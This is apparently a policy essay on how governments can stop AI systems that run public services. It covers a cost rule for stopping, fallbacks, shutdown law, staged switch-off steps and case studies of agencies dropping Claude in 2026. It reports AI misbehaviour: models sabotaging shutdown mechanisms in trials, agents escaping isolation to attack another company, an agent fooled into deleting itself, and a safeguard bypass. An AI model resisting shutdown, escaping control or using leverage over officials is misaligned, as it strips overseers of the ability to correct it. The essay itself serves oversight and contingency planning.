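This model is useful because it protects the service rather than the company that provides it. A government could require every supplier of AI administration to write and successfully test a plan for its own removal. If the plan failed the test, the agency could withhold further work from the supplier until it passed. This would give the supplier a commercial reason, which it otherwise lacks, to help make itself replaceable.

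Relying on a written fallback plan alone would be unwise. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, they instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it with public guarantees. Officials under pressure may prefer an improvised deal to a plan that nobody has used on a large bank. A minister deciding whether to switch off an AI-run administration could similarly leave a good fallback unused.

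### Comparing the harm of stopping with the danger of going on

A simple rule can help the minister decide. The government should stop the system if

p × D > H

where p is the probability that the system is engaged in serious misconduct, D is the damage that a stop would prevent if it is, and H is the harm of stopping. Multiplying p by D gives the average damage that a stop would prevent. Damage that the system has already done doesn't count, because no stop can prevent it.

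Suppose, for illustration, that D is $50 billion and H is $5 billion. The minister should then stop the system only if p is above 10%. A fallback that cuts H to $0.5 billion lowers the threshold to 1%, so the government can act on a suspicion it would otherwise have to ignore, with no new evidence against the AI.

H, the harm of stopping, also limits what a blackmailer can get. A government that considered only the case in front of it would pay up to $5 billion to avoid a stop that cost $5 billion, but no more than $0.5 billion if it had the fallback. Even without a fallback, a threat that raised p to 80% would raise the expected damage, p × D, to $40 billion. That is more than the $5 billion cost of stopping, so the minister should stop the system instead of paying. Blackmail of this kind therefore works best when the harm of stopping is greater than any damage the blackmailer seems likely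 to do.

The minister might also be able to investigate first. Suppose an investigation takes a week and shows for certain whether the system is guilty, and that a guilty system does $5 billion of its $50 billion damage in that week. Stopping at once costs $5 billion whether the system is guilty or not. Investigating first costs nothing if the system is innocent and $10 billion if it is guilty, made up of $5 billion in damage during the week and $5 billion for then stopping it. If the probability of guilt is 20%, investigating first costs $2 billion on average, so the minister should investigate, even though 20% is well above the 10% threshold.

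With the fallback, stopping at once costs $0.5 billion, while investigating first costs $1.1 billion on average, so the minister should stop the system and investigate afterwards.

| | Without a good fallback | With a good fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of stopping | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Probability above which stopping is better than never stopping | 10% | 1% |
| Probability above which stopping is better than investigating for a week | 50% | 9% |

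A real investigation would rarely give a certain answer, especially about an AI that was trying to hide something, so waiting is less attractive than the table suggests.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every loss as an amount of money that the country can eventually recover, but some losses are permanent. If an AI system used an extra month in office to make itself impossible to remove, no later government could correct the mistake. Averages are a poor guide to a loss that a country can suffer only once. Druzin and colleagues argue from the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting when harm may be serious and irreversible.

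This argument supports stopping an AI early, but it doesn't settle every case, because stopping can also cause irreversible harm. If a city switches off its AI dispatcher and ambulances arrive late, some people will die. Druzin and colleagues quote a well-known criticism that the precautionary principle can be "paralyzing", because action and inaction both carry risks. The minister still has to judge which loss is larger and which is more likely to be permanent. Precaution clearly favours stopping an AI that runs benefits when a good fallback would prevent most of the harm, but it may not favour stopping one that runs dispatch when there are no trained staff to take over.

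False alarms are another problem. Under the rule, a minister with the cheap fallback should act on a 2% suspicion. If 50 such cases arise, on average 49 of the systems the government stops will be innocent. Stopping all 50 costs $25 billion and prevents an average of $50 billion of damage, but few ministers would keep their jobs after ten pointless interruptions of disability benefits, and staff would stop taking the alarms seriously. An attacker could also set off false alarms to cause disruption or to make officials ignore the real one.

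An agency can reduce this problem by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. If the suspicion is weak, it may be enough to bar the agents from certain actions, such as refusing claims or changing bank details. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can take effect after a warning, before anyone understands the fault. Such limits make sense where a mistaken stop does little harm, as in licensing, but they make much less sense in emergency dispatch.

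The rule also doesn't account for who is harmed. A month's delay harms poor people first, while the damage from misconduct might fall on everyone or on people not yet born. Losing a dollar does far more harm to a claimant with $25 in cash than to the Treasury. The minister should weight losses accordingly, which raises H for benefits and makes the fallback more valuable.

Finally, the rule depends on estimates that may be unreliable. The probability of misconduct may be little more than a guess, and the people who know most about H are usually those who run the system and want to keep it. The rule is therefore more useful for showing how much a fallback is worth than for deciding exactly when a minister should act.

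### Gradual disempowerment

The warnings about "irreversible entanglement" in *Superintelligence Strategy* concern passive leverage over a whole economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could lead people to lose control even if no AI seizes power. Companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems replace people in these roles, companies and states have less reason to serve people's interests.

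In a milder version of this future, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, while wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy. But AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions, and people would have less say over what the wealth was used for. The economy would look healthy in the usual statistics, so there might be no obvious moment to object.

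The controllers' absences in 2019 show one way people now influence a government. A few tired employees could put pressure on the President and Congress because aircraft couldn't fly safely without them. If AI directed the aircraft, a government could leave its remaining workers unpaid for longer, which people who dislike strikes in essential services might welcome. But the leverage would pass to whoever controlled the AI, and they might be much harder to vote out or replace.

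*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose influence. The paper is right to question this, because governments face elections, scandals and accidents, any of which could lead one to switch a system off. But dependence makes such an interruption less likely, so the assumption becomes more plausible the further the process has gone.

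People can hand work over to AI without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost any realistic way to restore their influence. A government can test whether people still have a way to regain control of public services. If one region can pay benefits for a month without AI, people there have probably kept enough control over benefits to take the work back, but the test doesn't show whether the same is true in the rest of the economy.

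### Reasons to doubt that dependence would stop a government

Governments survive shutdowns, so they might survive a switch-off too. Funding lapses are weak evidence for this because the law lets the most urgent work continue. A better example is the FAA's decision on 13 November 2026 to halt flights across the United States "for reasons of safety" (O’Brien, 2026, *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop due to 'extraordinary circumstances'*). This was the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines still cancelled more than 2,300 flights two days later, on Sunday, but only 300 on Monday (CNA, 2026, *US air travel largely returns to normal as funding flight brews*).

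So officials will sometimes deliberately stop an essential service, at great expense and without a substitute. This counts against the strongest form of the continuity barrier, in which nobody ever dares to do so. But the officials who grounded aircraft expected to restart the same system soon, and aircraft are safe on the ground. An agency that wants to remove its AI permanently doesn't plan to restart the same system, and it can't safely pause because it has to keep paying people.

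A government could also replace the AI it distrusts with a competitor's. Several companies now sell capable models, which limits what any one supplier can demand. Switching is probably the best answer to a supplier that threatens to leave, provided the agency has already tested the second model on its own cases. Switching isn't always easy. When the Pentagon told its staff to stop using Claude, it allowed for exemptions.

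Rival models are a weaker safeguard against misconduct by the AI. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so rival models may share the same mistakes or hidden aims. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems with shared data or operating conditions can fail together, and that running more copies of a dangerous process can make it harder to interrupt. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though it is unclear how they would behave in a public agency.

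The most awkward objection is that people can stage the harm that a stop appears to cause. In November 2025 some Democrats accused the Trump administration of cutting flights to add pressure to end the shutdown. Duffy denied it and said he was responding to pilots' concerns, according to Michigan Public's *Why flight disruptions could linger even after the government shutdown ends* (2025). The FAA had some evidence for its decision, including the rise in short-staffed sites and safety reports from people who use the system. But a cut can be both justified and politically convenient, and outsiders could not easily check whether 10% was the right figure.

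Harm that has already happened can also be used as leverage. *Trump administration seeks to deflect responsibility for nationwide ground stop* (Landers, 2026) reports that within three days of the halt in November 2026, the administration was asking for tens of billions of dollars to improve air traffic control, while Democrats questioned the price and pointed to billions already approved for an overhaul.

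An AI supplier could exaggerate in the same way, by telling the minister that a stop would leave two million people unpaid when a stored payment file would cover most of them. So could the agents, if they write the reports on how much the agency depends on them. Staged harm deters a minister who believes it as much as real harm does, so showing that some harm is staged doesn't remove the continuity barrier. But if some of the harm is staged, a government can cheaply lower that part of the barrier by having auditors independent of the ministry and the supplier estimate H from a drill with the AI off.

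## Carrying out a switch-off, and what the removal of Claude from US agencies showed

Suppose the minister decides to stop the benefits agency's AI agents. Someone must have the legal power to order this, and someone must have a duty to keep paying two million people in the meantime. Laws on stopping AI grant that power only in some cases and hardly ever impose that duty.

### Who may order a stop, and who keeps the service going

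The EU's AI Act goes further than most laws. According to *The Law of Stop*, Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build in a "stop" button or its equivalent, and the organisation using the system to make sure that someone really oversees it. But the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or how much evidence they need. Article 26(5) also requires users to suspend a system they have reason to consider a risk, but it sets no conditions for restarting it.

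The Act also does not define a "safe state" for an office that people depend on. For the benefits agency, a sensible definition would be that existing claimants keep getting paid and nobody loses a benefit.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed a weak duty on developers to consider how a shutdown would affect critical infrastructure, but developers can't run a benefits office. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 covers critical infrastructure controlled by AI, but it only requires operators to have a risk management policy. American state laws on AI generally require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and don't give anyone the power to halt a running system.

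The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Companies would risk penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

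One situation that would allow an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Unlawful refusals of disability benefits might not count as catastrophic, so a minister would still need a separate power over the agency's own agents.

The bill would also create a new way for an agency to lose its AI. Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a model because of something the model did at a chemical company, and a benefits agency using the same model would lose its agents that day. Roll Call doesn't mention any requirement to keep services running when this happens. A government would therefore need a fallback even if it fully trusted its agents.

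*The Law of Stop* compares forty national, international and private instruments on AI, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. The article proposes a duty to keep agentic systems stoppable at several points, an emergency power over the infrastructure they run on, and access to the evidence for supervisors. It also recommends preparing for stops that fail, including with fallbacks that work without AI.

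For a public service, this last proposal amounts to a duty to be able to maintain a minimum level of service without the AI. The law could define that minimum, such as repeating last month's payment to every existing claimant, and name the official who must be able to deliver it. The duty should apply from the day the agents start work. If it were only a condition for switching them off, a ministry that had neglected its fallback could argue that it wasn't allowed to stop the agents, and the law would have made them harder to switch off.

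The power to stop the agents should also belong to a particular person on duty. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Similarly, if every senior official in an agency is allowed to stop the agents, each could end up waiting for somebody else to do it.

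### Seven steps in order

An abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the very leak that the operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in stages. A benefits agency can do this too:

1. **Limit new actions.** The agency bars the agents from refusing claims, cutting payments and changing bank details. They can still approve simple claims.
2. **Hold irreversible actions.** Terminations, debt collection and deletions go into a queue, and nothing leaves it until a person has looked at it.
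3. **Copy the records.** Staff save the claims, the payment files and the agents' own notes where the agents can't reach them.
4. **Move the service in groups.** Staff or simple software take over one group of claimants, check the results, then take the next.
5. **Verify the stop.** People outside the project confirm that the agents no longer act anywhere.
6. **Reconcile the cases.** Staff compare what the agents did, what the fallback did and what claimants should have received.
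7. **Set conditions for resuming.** The agency writes down what would have to be true before any of the agents' work restarts.

The first two steps take effect fastest and give the agency time for the fourth. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 200 disabled claimants a day and the agency moves everyone to the fallback over 20 working days. The agents would wrongly refuse about 2,000 more people before the move was complete. A ban on refusals would prevent this, so the agency could move people more slowly.

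Moving claimants to the fallback in groups is useful because the fallback will have faults too. If it pays 3% of people the wrong amount and the first group has 20,000 claimants, 600 people are affected before staff notice, rather than the 60,000 who would be if the agency moved all two million at once. But a gradual move only works if the agents obey the limits. An agency that suspects tampering or deception should copy the records before the agents can tell that anything has changed, then move everyone at once and accept more mistakes.

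The limits mustn't depend on the agents' cooperation. *The Law of Stop* describes more than 100,000 trials in which researchers gave 13 models a task and a shutdown mechanism. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish the task, even when the researchers explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when this instruction was in the standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank a user's message. These situations were artificial. In a test built from realistic, harmless tasks, resisting shutdown was among the less common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%, but that rate is still far too high for a system that pays two million people.

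A model can't pay anyone by itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the payment system carries it out. The agency can therefore take away the program's passwords and keys without telling the model anything.

Agents can also obey too easily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger changed their display name to match its owner's. This is another reason to require two officials for any stop, and the system must be able to check who they are.

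The agency can verify the stop with evidence that doesn't come from the agents. The bank can confirm that no new instructions are arriving, the supplier can show that usage has fallen to zero, and the network team can look for unexplained traffic. Staff can also plant an invented claim where only the agents would find it, and if the claim is decided, something is still running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which covers the much larger problem of halting AI development worldwide, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that software controls may be easier to subvert than other controls. This is a good reason to include at least one check that involves another organisation's computers.

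The hardest part of resuming is resisting pressure to do it too early, which will build as the backlog grows. Before restarting the agents, the agency could require that someone has found the cause of the problem, that the repaired agents decide the old disputed cases correctly, and that outside reviewers agree. The agents could then restart with 1% of claims and no power to refuse anyone. If these conditions are still unmet after, say, six months, the agency should start planning to do without the agents permanently.

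### Instructions that outlast the model

Halting the model stops new decisions, but other systems will go on carrying out the old ones. For example, if the agents sent Monday's payment file to the bank on Friday and scheduled 3,000 letters that end people's benefits on the first of the month, the payments and letters would still go out without the model.

| Instruction already issued | If nobody acts | What staff should do |
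|---|---|---|
| Payment file at the bank | The bank pays it on Monday | Compare it with a stored copy, then let the sound payments run |
| Scheduled terminations | Claimants lose their benefit on the first of the month | Cancel them all and review them later |
| Orders to employers to deduct debts from wages | Deductions continue every payday | Write to the employers to suspend them |
| Requests for medical evidence | Replies arrive in a mailbox that only the agents read | Redirect them to caseworkers |
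| Tasks passed to other agents | The other agents carry on | Find them and withdraw their access too |

Staff need this list before they start paying people from the fallback. If they forget that part of Monday's file is already at the bank, they could pay 20,000 people twice. At $600 each, the duplicate payments would total $12 million, and the agency would probably recover little of it.

The last row may be the most difficult. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and broke out to the internet, and 700 of them attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion but could hardly switch off the agents, because it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI needed four days to trace the attack to its own agents. A benefits agency would at least know which agents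 it hired, but it may not know which others they have been working with.

### Civilian agencies drop Claude

The removal of Claude from US agencies in 2026 is probably the largest case so far of a government ordering its own agencies to stop using an AI system. It followed a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic, Claude's developer, wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

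On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk and said military contractors could no longer do business with it, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports.

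The US government objected to the supplier's terms, not to wrong answers from Claude, so it could keep using the model for months while it looked for a replacement. A minister who finds that an AI-run service has been making unlawful refusals has much less time to replace it.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing and had only been trying Claude out, stopped shortly after the announcement on the Friday. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) immediately cut off access for all its staff. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers who had used Claude to write code moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. A spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily".

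Thousands of State Department employees used a chatbot to summarise, draft and translate. It already ran on several models, so officials could remove one and keep the chatbot. NASA had no obvious replacement for its two Claude chatbots, one in a pilot and the other planned, but said it would meet the six-month deadline.

These agencies could act quickly because Claude was helping their staff, and nobody outside the agencies was waiting for it to make a decision. If an engineer loses a coding assistant, the code may be late. Most of the agencies whose plans are known also replaced Claude with other AI or already had other models in place. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can change suppliers quickly for this kind of work, but very weak evidence that an agency could give the work back to people, because hardly any agency seems to have tried.

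The removal of Claude also confirms how little agencies know about their dependencies. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considers almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude at all, despite the 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to review possible cyberattacks, but through a product from Andesite AI that accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud.

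HHS switched off staff access to Claude before it began contingency planning. The following Monday, it told the technology heads of its divisions to start planning by "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives", but not to change anything yet. It was still waiting for guidance on other systems that used Claude. Working in this order did no reported harm with a chatbot, but with a system that paid benefits, officials would have discovered the dependencies when the payments failed.

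### Court orders in the middle of a removal

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal court in California paused the government's implementation of the President's order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, had removed Anthropic from its AI website and its list of approved suppliers on the first day. After the ruling, it restored Anthropic to both and offered Claude in its own chatbot again, according to GSA (2026).

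The ban had been in force across the civilian government for 27 days when the court paused it. Agencies that had hurried to remove Claude could use it again, though the Treasury's engineers didn't have to give up their new tools.

The Pentagon's ban survived because the department had also relied on a second law, which a different court handles. That court, the federal appeals court in Washington, left the designation under the second law in place and then upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). For about half a year, the model's legal position depended on which department was using it.

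A company that supplies a benefits agency would have just as much reason to sue. A judge might then pause the switch-off after staff had moved 600,000 claimants but while the agents still handled the other 1.4 million. The agency could reduce this risk with a contract that lets it suspend the agents at any time, without proving a fault, in return for a fixed payment to the supplier. The supplier could still argue about money, but it would have weaker grounds for asking a court to order the agents turned back on.

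### The Pentagon takes seven months

Removing Claude from the military was much harder. In March Anthropic was the only company with AI models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude mainly searched large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns, faster than analysts could. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses classified data to find and rank targets. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites reports that American forces were using Claude in their campaign in Iran.

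On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Davies called the products an "unacceptable supply chain risk", but a unit could apply to keep Claude for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists". The unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk, and only Davies could grant approval.

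This is the continuity barrier in an official document. The Pentagon considered the risk unacceptable but was prepared to accept it wherever stopping would have left a gap. The rule handled that problem fairly well because it made stopping the default, required the unit to prove it needed an exemption, and gave one named person the decision. A benefits ministry could copy it and put an expiry date on every exemption so that temporary ones don't become permanent.

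*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the memo told officials to give priority to systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. This is the opposite of starting with a small group where mistakes do little harm, but it makes sense if officials fear the AI more than they fear a clumsy replacement. A benefits agency should start with its easiest claimants if its agents are merely careless, but with whatever the agents could damage most if it suspects sabotage.

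Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they had stopped using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that few suppliers could easily prove this, because their software might contain freely available code that came from Anthropic. Turner expected many requests for exemptions.

The Pentagon found another supplier quickly, but replacing Claude took longer. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Elon Musk's company xAI had also recently agreed to provide its model Grok for classified work, though sources quoted in Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* doubted that it could simply take Claude's place. More than three months after the blacklisting, the Pentagon was still testing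 models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic. He said that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute.

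The Pentagon had completely stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in Ferreira's *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (2026). That was 220 days after the President's order and about a month after the deadline. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says nobody explained the delay. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) plausibly attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

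If Michael's estimate was right, the last tenth of the removal took at most 25 days, about the same pace as the rest. So there is no sign that a few systems were impossible to move off Claude, and the complete stop suggests that no exemption was still in use. But it is unclear what the 90% measured. If it counted programs, the share of important tasks could be far lower.

Former military personnel and contractors told the BBC that people were still actively using Claude to analyse data in the week before the Pentagon's statement, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). Maven analyses data, and Michael had said that its work moved months earlier. The two accounts could both be true if the analysis was in the remaining tenth, outside Maven. If it was in Maven, a senior official was wrong about the best-known system in the removal. Either way,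 a minister shouldn't accept a project's own progress figures as proof that an AI system is off.

Private use makes this even harder to check. One official with access to the military's AI platform told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do as much work with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether any of this was government work. But staff who lose a tool they like will be tempted to keep using it elsewhere, so an agency that has switched off its agents should ask staff directly whether they are doing this.

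Anthropic could have made the removal much harder. Hegseth's order depended on the company continuing to serve the military during the phase-out, in the middle of a war. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to help with a "smooth transition" and said that troops shouldn't lose important tools during major combat operations. The company fought the ban in court, but there are no reports that it sabotaged the removal or that Claude resisted it.

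That makes the seven months a favourable case in some ways. The Pentagon had a cooperative supplier, rival models and plenty of money, and it still missed its deadline. But it was also fighting a war and had to work on classified networks, where every new model needs approval. A benefits agency might replace one AI with another faster than that. Replacing it with caseworkers would probably take longer, because the Pentagon still had its analysts throughout.

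### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

A supplier can withdraw a model far more quickly than its customers can end their reliance on it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let it identify software weaknesses and show how to exploit them.

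The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report cited in *The Law of Stop*. The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude from its own systems, and the difficulty of turning off a model can explain only a small part of that time.

The withdrawal did little visible damage to public services, but this is hardly reassuring about switching off a model that had run a country's benefits system for five years. Fable had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and older models presumably did nearly as well for most work.

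The removal of Claude also shows how a selective stop can turn into a full one. The government wanted to exclude one group of users, but the supplier couldn't separate them from the rest. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it ordered its supplier to stop the agents for disability claims only, and the supplier could only turn off the whole account. The agency should test a selective stop on a quiet day to find out whether its supplier can carry one out.

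Anthropic disputed the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. The government never published the order or a specific finding about national security, so outsiders can't tell whether the stop was justified.

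The return was more orderly. Anthropic trained a *classifier*, a program that screens requests, to block the method that the researchers had demonstrated. Access came back in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Repairing a known fault and restoring access gradually is a reasonable way to resume, but blocking one bypass gives little assurance about others. A benefits agency that has corrected one unlawful reason for refusing people should likewise assume that its agents may have others, and keep the ban on refusals for some time after they restart.

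An agency whose agents ran on a model like Fable could lose them without choosing to, and have only those 90 minutes to get its fallback working. That might be enough for a benefits office between payment dates, but not for a control room without dispatchers already on shift.
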